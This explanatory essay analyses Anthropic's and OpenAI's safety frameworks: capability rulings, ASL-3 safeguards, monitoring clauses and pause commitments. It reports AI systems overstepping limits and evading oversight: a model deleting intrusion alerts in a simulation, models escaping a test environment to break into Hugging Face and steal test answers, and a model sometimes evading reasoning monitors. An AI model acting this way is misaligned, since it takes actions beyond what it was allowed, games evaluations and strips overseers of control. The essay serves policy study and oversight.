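Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force at the time, sorted safeguards into levels. Every earlier model had run under the baseline level, ASL-2. The relevant capability threshold for Opus 4 was CBRN-3, the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic imagined an attacker with funding and up to a year, but no special expertise, and compared what this person could do using the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023, a fixed point of comparison like OpenAI's.

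Anthropic did not define "significantly" with a number. It conceded that it did not know how to choose a specific threshold, and kept a confidential list of worrying abilities instead. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes, but the public can't use it to check a ruling.

A model received a full assessment when it was notably more capable than the last model assessed, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Testers had to show that they had mapped the likely routes to harm, that the model lacked the necessary skills, and that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit those skills.

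The findings went into a capability report, which had to argue that the threshold was still far enough away. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4, the company's Frontier Red Team wrote the report, and a second internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, and these two made the decision. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results. Before going ahead, the two officials had to send their decision and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, but they did not need approval from either.

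Anthropic then had to argue in a safeguards report that the protections were good enough, and the same two people ruled on it. For misuse, red-teamers had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic set no minimum number of testing hours and no pass mark, reasoning that these depend on how well it monitors use and how fast it can fix a vulnerability. This standard is harder to check than the 500 hours in the imaginary Alder example.

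If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic could have used temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those had failed too, it would have withdrawn the model or deleted the weights. It needed neither step because it had started preparing early. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did somewhat better than its predecessors on biological tasks, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 for its next top model whether or not tests showed it was needed.

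### What the tests found

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out tests, which can only show that a model is below the threshold, and rule-in tests, which are meant to show that the model has crossed it. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually need human participants.

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25% for the internet-only group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released the same day), and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Every participant made at least one error that would have made the plan fail.

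The Opus 4 group therefore scored 2.53 times as well as the internet group. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. The Opus 4 ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the threshold. That was sensible, because the groups were small and both averages had a margin of 13 points. If both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

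The upper line, the ratio that Anthropic associated with significant risk, was also flawed, because the trial could not have produced a ratio that high. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect score from everyone using Claude would have given a ratio of only 4.

The table compares the two models on this trial and on the main automated tests.

| Test | Line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
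| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the internet group's score is acceptable | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | At least expert level on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

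The last test was no longer useful, since even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Anthropic also distrusted the scoring of the 33 questions, which people had graded by hand. The long, multi-step virology tasks, which the model did with tools, were more informative. On one of them, Opus 4 passed the score that was meant to show a model had reached the threshold.

Deloitte's specialists also spent three days trying to get weapons help from the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

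Nearly all of this evidence concerns biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American AI institutes. The US nuclear security agency tested for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

### Ruling that the threshold could not be excluded

Anthropic could have defended three rulings on these numbers. The virology score of 83% was evidence that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, while the planning trial, the fatal errors and the 33 questions were evidence that it had not. Anthropic chose the middle ruling, applying the new safeguards without having confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model nears a threshold, and that Anthropic was still studying whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards.

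This ruling was enough to bring ASL-3 into force because the policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic. If the policy had instead required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 under ASL-2 while it ran more trials, possibly for months. At worst, a dangerous model would have been in public use throughout. Under the rule-out standard, the worst case was some unnecessary filtering of biology questions. The first outcome is so much worse that the standard seems right, at least when the safeguards are not too burdensome.

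Anthropic described the step as "precautionary" and "provisional", and reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further tests cleared the model, but its policy made ASL-3 an obligation once the officials had doubts about Opus 4. The policy said that if the company could not make the required showing, it "will act as though" the model had passed the threshold. The provisional status also makes the reporting duty ambiguous. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model "requires" more than ASL-2, and a company could argue that a model under provisional protection does not yet require it. The policy also set no deadline for resolving the doubt.

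The standard leaves room for discretion. Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both long virology tasks, a range that called for further evaluation, but Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold and released it under ASL-2. Anthropic weighed all the evidence together, including the weaker result in the planning trial, which is reasonable when tests disagree. But the outcome then depended on how much doubt two executives were willing to tolerate, which readers cannot check against the scores.

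Anthropic also had to rule out the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns helping moderately resourced state programmes, and it did so with more confidence. Opus 4 was no better than Sonnet 3.7 at the more creative biology tasks, and a specialist who questioned it for two days found it unlikely to help experts to a worrying degree. But Anthropic had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

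Anthropic had dropped that promise by March 2025, arguing that capability thresholds do not fall into neat levels. Its spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company later added that the current one did define the thresholds for ASL-4. That is true, but the original promise had also covered the tests that would give warning of them. The gap matters for the rule-out standard because, if Anthropic had been unable to rule out CBRN-4, it would have had to apply safeguards that nobody had written down. This gave it a strong reason to rule the threshold out.

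### What ASL-3 added

The main addition for users was a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate language models that screen users' messages and Claude's answers, and block a narrow class of dangerous material as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

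Anthropic concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around the safeguards that work on most questions in a field, rather than on blocking every piece of harmful information. Its advisers believed that an attacker would need help over many conversations, so a single fact, such as the formula of a known nerve agent, would matter little. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks that still produce detailed and accurate answers, since many jailbreaks also make the model less capable.

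Other measures were meant to catch what the filters missed. Slower, more accurate classifiers reviewed conversations afterwards. A bug bounty paid researchers who reported universal jailbreaks, and contractors watched public forums and black markets for other jailbreaks. Anthropic planned to retrain its filters against each new method within days or weeks. It also let vetted organisations, such as those doing legitimate biology, apply for exemptions from some of the filters, and kept monitoring how they used the exemptions.

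Anthropic protected the weights with more than 100 new security controls. Employees needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights, and their access expired automatically. Company computers ran only approved software. The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes a second (both figures are invented), a thief would need more than 27 hours to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice. In May 2025 these limits were preliminary, and Anthropic said only that it expected to make them tight enough over time.

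Anthropic had estimated that this standard would take 5% to 10% of its employees. It reported 5.2%, just above the low end of that range. It did not claim to have eliminated the danger, and said its first version of ASL-3 would almost certainly be imperfect. Its testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might work, which it said it knew how to fix. It kept the promise to maintain or improve these protections when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

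### The change to the security standard eight days before release

On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the list of people from whom ASL-3 must protect the weights. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as those who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, who have no such access, but left out the employees best placed to steal the weights.

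Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security. For weapons, it feared that many people would get a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It thought the few employees able to steal the weights barely changed this risk. For automated AI research, it feared that the AI itself would sabotage work inside the company, which has little to do with theft.

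Critics replied that a thief with a commercial motive could still spread the model widely, regardless of which route terrorists were most likely to take. They also noted that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the new wording excluded. The list of attackers still included criminal gangs, which commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so protection against them is hard to separate from protection against insiders.

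The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had lowered the requirement because it had not met the old one. No public evidence settles this. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures, and it published the change and the reason for it before the release. But the company was the only judge of its own compliance, and the change would have attracted much less suspicion if it had come a few weeks earlier or after an outside audit.

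The new definition later caused a second dispute. In a LessWrong post, Habryka asked whether Anthropic was protected against Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run its models. Anthropic had promised in its policy to protect against corporate espionage teams, and executives at those companies might be able to give such a team physical access to the machines. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that ASL-3 covered everywhere the models run. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope because staff at a partner company can also count as insiders.

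Habryka thought few readers would interpret "insider" that way. He estimated that it would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, but admitted that he did not know why the text referred to access to "systems", even after asking around. He promised to push for a clearer version. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolves unintended ambiguities, so Anthropic's reading would have prevailed anyway. Habryka agreed that the espionage he described was unlikely, but the exchange shows that even a specific required response can leave its writers and readers with very different ideas of whom it covers.

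### Rulings on the AI research threshold, 2025 to early 2026

Anthropic applied the same procedure to the AI R&D-4 threshold, which covers models that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had identified and reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own goals.

In May 2025, the tests still seemed able to rule this out. Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of research tasks, well below the 0.6 cutoff. But the older Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.44 on the same tasks, and Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. If so, Opus 4's low score reflected weak elicitation as well as limited ability.

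Anthropic also asked four of its researchers, after each had spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own work, whether it could replace a junior colleague. All four said no. This is weak evidence by itself, because even if half of the company's researchers had thought it could, there would be about a 6% chance that four picked at random would all say no.

The rule for the survey was also lenient. Anthropic would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the speed-up was below threefold. In a group of 16, seven people could say that the model had reached the threshold and Anthropic could still rule it out. The policy required the company to show that a model was unlikely to have the ability, which is doubtful when a large minority of experts say it does.

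Opus 4 was far enough from the AI R&D-4 threshold that this hardly mattered. In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) completed a trial version of the written case for Opus 4, with a review by METR, as practice for models that would need one. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out AI R&D-4 from test scores alone, so it used expert judgement and a staff survey to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

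By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* describes one task in which the model had to make code run faster. The threshold was a hundredfold speed-up, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with experimental tools, compared with about 73-fold in Opus 4's best run. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's ruling now rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity, quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. A median doubling would fall below the threefold line from 2025, but the wide spread suggests that the participants were not measuring the same thing.

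Surveys have an advantage over tests because the threshold describes a job at Anthropic, and the people who do that work and supervise junior colleagues know it better than any benchmark designer. But they also work for the company whose release depends on their answer, and 16 people are too few to give a precise one. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the release was right but that the system for making such decisions had broken down, though he considered every other company's system worse.

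For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have concluded, as it had for Opus 4, that it could not rule out the model having reached the threshold. This would have required little more of the company, because ASL-3 security was already in place and it chose to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Instead, it ruled that the model was below the threshold and applied most of the response regardless. Users of Opus 4.6 probably got much the same protection as they would have otherwise, but the burden of proof had shifted. In May 2025, inconclusive tests had been enough to activate the safeguards. Nine months later, when tests again left the question open, Anthropic relied on the opinions of its staff.

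## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had reached a dangerous level of hacking ability, so it treated the model as if it had. Anthropic faced a similar doubt about Opus 4.6 that month and relied on a staff survey to clear the model. A watchdog group later alleged that OpenAI had put only part of the required response in place. The dispute was about one bullet point in OpenAI's safety framework.

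### From four grades to two thresholds

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Each model got one grade without safeguards and another with them. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that grade was high or below. OpenAI tied its protection of the weights to the grade without safeguards, which makes sense because someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

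Under the release rule, the staff who judged the safeguards also decided whether the model exceeded the threshold. A Seoul threshold that measures risk after safeguards has the same weakness.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its thresholds only by what a model can do. OpenAI then judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

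| Area | High | Response to High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Security controls, and misuse safeguards before outside release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Security controls, misuse safeguards for outside release, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
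| AI self-improvement | Equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Security controls | Is a superhuman research agent, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In all three areas, the response to Critical is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

The determination procedure starts with automated tests that have preset warning scores. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the results along with any other evidence and can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials. It also judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard the framework doesn't quantify. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outside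 testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

### Two precautionary rulings

OpenAI first applied the High threshold in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, but took a precautionary approach, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4 two months earlier. OpenAI's decision was largely voluntary, because its framework has no rule requiring such precaution, as Anthropic's policy did.

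The safeguards included a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model judged whether an answer was dangerous. OpenAI later treated the GPT-5 models as High in biology too. None of these decisions triggered the misalignment clause, because it appears only in the cybersecurity row.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past cyberattacks that caused severe harm had all required three skills: finding advanced ways into a system, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of OpenAI's tests for these skills, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. In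 one simulation, it found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts that its intrusion had set off.

In OpenAI's view, passing the three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. It concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the High level.

Red-teamers testing the misuse safeguards spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would defeat the monitor, and found six. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. The Safety Advisory Group still found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI argued that new jailbreaks would be hard to discover, that it could detect the accounts using them, and that it could fix the jailbreaks quickly. The framework sets no pass mark, so OpenAI could accept these results. The imaginary Alder,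 which had to withstand 500 hours of attack, would have failed with them.

### One bullet point and two readings

The watchdog complained about the other half of the response, the protections against the model itself. A misaligned model might deceive its overseers, hide its abilities or sabotage research, and a model that is good at hacking has more ways to do so. The framework calls for misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard "for large-scale internal deployment".

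The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In the group's reading, a High rating triggers every bullet in the row, and the bullet requiring these safeguards adds only the condition that the internal deployment be large.

OpenAI relied on the neighbouring column, which describes the risk that the safeguards are meant to reduce. There the framework warns that models able to get around OpenAI's monitoring could undermine its control of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had intended to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy and that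 the safeguards were therefore not required.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The column of responses is headed "risk-specific", so it is fair to ask which risk each response addresses, and the row describes no other danger from internal use. Even a sympathetic commentary on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, summarised the clause much as the Midas Project later did but hedged with "probably".

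The framework's separate table of abilities that OpenAI is still studying also supports the watchdog's reading. Its entry for long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in any area. If the cybersecurity bullet also applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would add little to that entry.

The framework also lists arguments a company could make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, including that the model cannot act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI was meant to present a lack of autonomy as a defence in a safeguards report to the Safety Advisory Group. In OpenAI's reading, a lack of autonomy means that it doesn't have to produce the report. The Midas Project's reading therefore seems more natural, although this doesn't mean that OpenAI invented its intention afterwards.

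The difference matters because OpenAI could not have met the requirement at the time. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but reviewed the activity only afterward. OpenAI concedes in the system card that such review could not prevent harm and would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

### Different burdens of proof for two abilities

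OpenAI's defence also depended on a factual claim about autonomy, for which there was little evidence. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its claim, since a less advanced OpenAI model already ranked first in the world on measures of autonomous work.

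The system card contains evidence on both sides. The security firm Irregular tested the model on scenarios that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. But OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested improved long-horizon autonomy, and the US government's AI testing centre found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.

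OpenAI applied opposite burdens of proof to two nearly identical abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack without a human directing it. A model could have the first ability and lack the second if a person had to step in between stages. Still, a company that can't rule out the first can hardly be confident that the model lacks the second. If OpenAI had asked in both cases whether it could rule out the ability, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the clause.

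OpenAI disclosed most of this itself, but only on the day of the release. In a note in the system card, it called the wording "ambiguous", explained the intended meaning and promised to make it more explicit in future versions. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before relying on it. Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the rule unclear.

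### What the authorities have decided

The complaint had legal weight because SB 53, a California law in effect since January, required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The state Attorney General's office told Fortune that it would not confirm or deny an investigation.

No authority seems to have ruled on the complaint. Fortune's July coverage reported neither a penalty nor a finding in OpenAI's favour. The first public test of whether a vague framework binds the company that wrote it is therefore unresolved, and OpenAI's interpretation stands by default.

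### The models that escaped in July

The question of autonomy arose again, more alarmingly, in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke out of a closed test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

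These were later and stronger models, so the escape does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. But it shows that little time passed between a model that OpenAI judged to lack this ability and models that evidently had it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the escaped model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

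But the disputed clause might not have helped even on the Midas Project's reading, because it covers large-scale internal deployment and the models escaped during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests in which a model of Sol's ability or above uses tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, which suggests how much a company can save by reading a misalignment clause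 narrowly.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The escape also led critics to ask whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston thought they had, on a plain reading, but noted that the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI kept its classification of GPT-5.6 Sol at High.

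OpenAI took a different view of Astra, a model that had not been involved. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

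Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt also depends on the promise's wording. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest run until 28 August, but smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls. Taken literally, the promise requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" standards for Critical models, so the company could end the halt by writing the standards down. Another sentence in the framework closes most of this loophole by requiring sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model. However, nobody outside OpenAI can check those safeguards against a published Critical standard, because version 2 of the framework does not contain one.

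The framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. The company announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, but then released Astra under the old version. It does not seem to have published a third version by early December 2026.

OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. The table lists their ratings, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), alongside those of the two models that set the earlier precedents.

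| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | High | Critical | High |

In practice, OpenAI has gone well beyond the disputed clause. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment test that the model must pass before staff may use it, and monitoring of the model's full activity, including its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade this monitoring when testers instructed it to, so the safeguard may weaken as models improve. These measures are current practice, and until OpenAI changes the framework, it could drop them and return to its February reading.

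### Rewriting the sentence

A drafter could settle the February dispute in either side's favour by adding a few words. The watchdog's version would read, "Whenever we treat a model as High or Critical in cybersecurity, we will have misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard in place before large-scale internal deployment, even if the model lacks long-range autonomy." OpenAI's version would replace the last clause with "if the model has also shown long-range autonomy".

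The words "treat a model as" are meant to cover precautionary ratings. OpenAI never found that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold, and a company could argue that a precautionary rating does not trigger the full response. OpenAI did not argue this, but its later management might.

Both versions are clear, but neither assigns the burden of proof well. A third version keeps OpenAI's exception but requires the company to justify using it: "Before we let a model that we treat as High or Critical in cybersecurity use tools, in training, testing or everyday work, we will have misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard in place, unless the Safety Advisory Group has published its reasons for ruling out long-range autonomy."

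| Version | GPT-5.3-Codex in February | GPT-5.6 Sol in the July test |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog's | Safeguards due | Due only if a test counts as large-scale internal deployment |
| OpenAI's | Not due, on OpenAI's finding | Due only if a test counts and OpenAI had found long-range autonomy |
| Third | Due, unless OpenAI published a case that autonomy was absent | Due, with the same exception |

The third version would have been awkward for OpenAI in February, since the company would have had to publish a case built on proxy tests that it considered inadequate. This version also fails to cover models that a company has not yet rated, because the company does not yet "treat" them as anything. The second model that escaped in July was in this position, since it was unreleased and still being tested. The drafter would need to add a rule that a new model inherits the rating of its strongest predecessor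 until tests show that it deserves a lower one.

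## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to its removal in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause whenever its safety work fell behind. It removed this promise in February 2026, before any model had triggered it. OpenAI's narrower promise, to halt development at its Critical threshold, is still in its framework and still has loopholes.

### The promise of September 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. "Scaling" covered any broad gain in a model's abilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

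The rest of the policy clarified the "and/or", which looks evasive on its own. Anthropic divided its safeguards into containment measures, which mainly protect the weights from theft, and deployment measures, such as expert red-teaming. If containment measures were missing, Anthropic had to stop training. If only deployment measures were missing, it could finish the model but could not let customers or staff use it.

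Anthropic promised to pause training and work out how dangerous a model was if the model set off a warning test before the containment measures for the next level were ready.

| What Anthropic finds | What it does next |
|---|---|
| The test was too cautious and the model is not close to the dangerous level | Writes new tests, amends the policy, then resumes training |
| The model is close to the dangerous level | Resumes training only after defining the next safety level and putting its containment measures in place |
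| The model has already passed the dangerous level | Locks down the weights at once, while senior officials decide whether to delete them |

Under the terms in the first row, Anthropic could judge whether its own test had been too strict, but it had to amend the policy before training resumed, so outsiders would at least have seen the change.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying its partners with existing models during one. Few developers have made similar promises, although a company that needs revenue from its next model to pay its bills can't credibly promise to hold that model back.

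Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a summary of the policy, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said the company was adopting the rules unilaterally. Any pause would be temporary. Anthropic expected a pause to give staff an incentive to solve the safety problem, with help from its existing models, so that scaling could continue.

### A narrower pause in version 2

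Anthropic replaced the clause in October 2024, in the revision whose changelog Zhu found incomplete. By version 2.2, the last before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic promised to pause only if a model needed ASL-3 security that the company did not have. In that case, it would not train another model of equal or greater ability. It would also monitor any model in pretraining, the long first stage of training, and stop training it if it became as capable as the first model. Once the security was in place, training could continue even if the filters against misuse were not ready.

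This narrowing was reasonable in some respects. Weights kept on an isolated network, one of the temporary measures the policy allowed, may be as safe as they would be during a pause. But Anthropic still introduced the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the introduction would have expected a much broader pause than the detailed rules required.

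A pause also depends on tests that trigger it in time. In a review of the first year, Anthropic admitted several lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, which was probably true of the late tests. The failure to test for the margin was more serious, because a timely pause relied on it.

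Anthropic does not seem to have paused under either version. When Claude Opus 4 required stronger safeguards in May 2025, they were ready.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

A competitor exception can let a developer call off a pause even when the safeguards are missing. Its drafter has to decide what the competitor must have done, how sure the developer must be of it, how far the developer may lower its safeguards and what it must disclose. The four best-known versions differ on all of these.

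| Version | What rivals must be doing | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Creating risks that the developer cannot prevent in any other way | Continue past its own limits | Tell staff, the board and state authorities outright that its work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, as a rogue state might, when AI would help with defence | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and make the case publicly as far as possible |
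| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Passing a capability threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards, so that the world faces a serious risk | Lower the safeguards it requires | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Having developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires | Confirm the facts rigorously, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |

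Anthropic's first version of the clause covered only an extreme emergency, so it was less open to the complaint critics made in 2023 that such clauses let companies break their own rules. Anthropic also said it would measure a model's risk against a world without other advanced AI, rather than making the usual comparison with rivals, since other companies' dangerous models did not make its own acceptable.

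The complaint fits the 2024 version much better. That version required no emergency, and a rival only had to be "on track" to pass a threshold. Anthropic would judge the rival's safeguards itself, and the clause set no minimum for Anthropic's own. The clause was a footnote to the rule on amending the policy, so the board would have had to approve any loosening. After that vote, the promise to pause would not have been triggered, because the company would have met its new, lower standard.

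OpenAI's version is the most careful of the company clauses, but the minimum it requires drops if a rival's standard drops. If a rival has no filter, even a poor filter is more protective.

The usual argument for these exceptions is that one more unsafe model adds little danger once an unsafe model exists. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because a terrorist can choose the model with the weakest filter, but much less so for loss of control. If two companies each run a 1% risk that a model escapes permanently, the total risk is about 2%, and the second company has added as much as the first. OpenAI's condition about overall risk can account for this. In its footnote, Anthropic simply assumed that its own contribution would be small.

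### Anthropic's case for dropping the promise

Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. It argued that if careful developers paused, careless ones would take the lead and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

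In its announcement, Anthropic added three practical reasons. Its models had come close to thresholds without clearly passing them, so the evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

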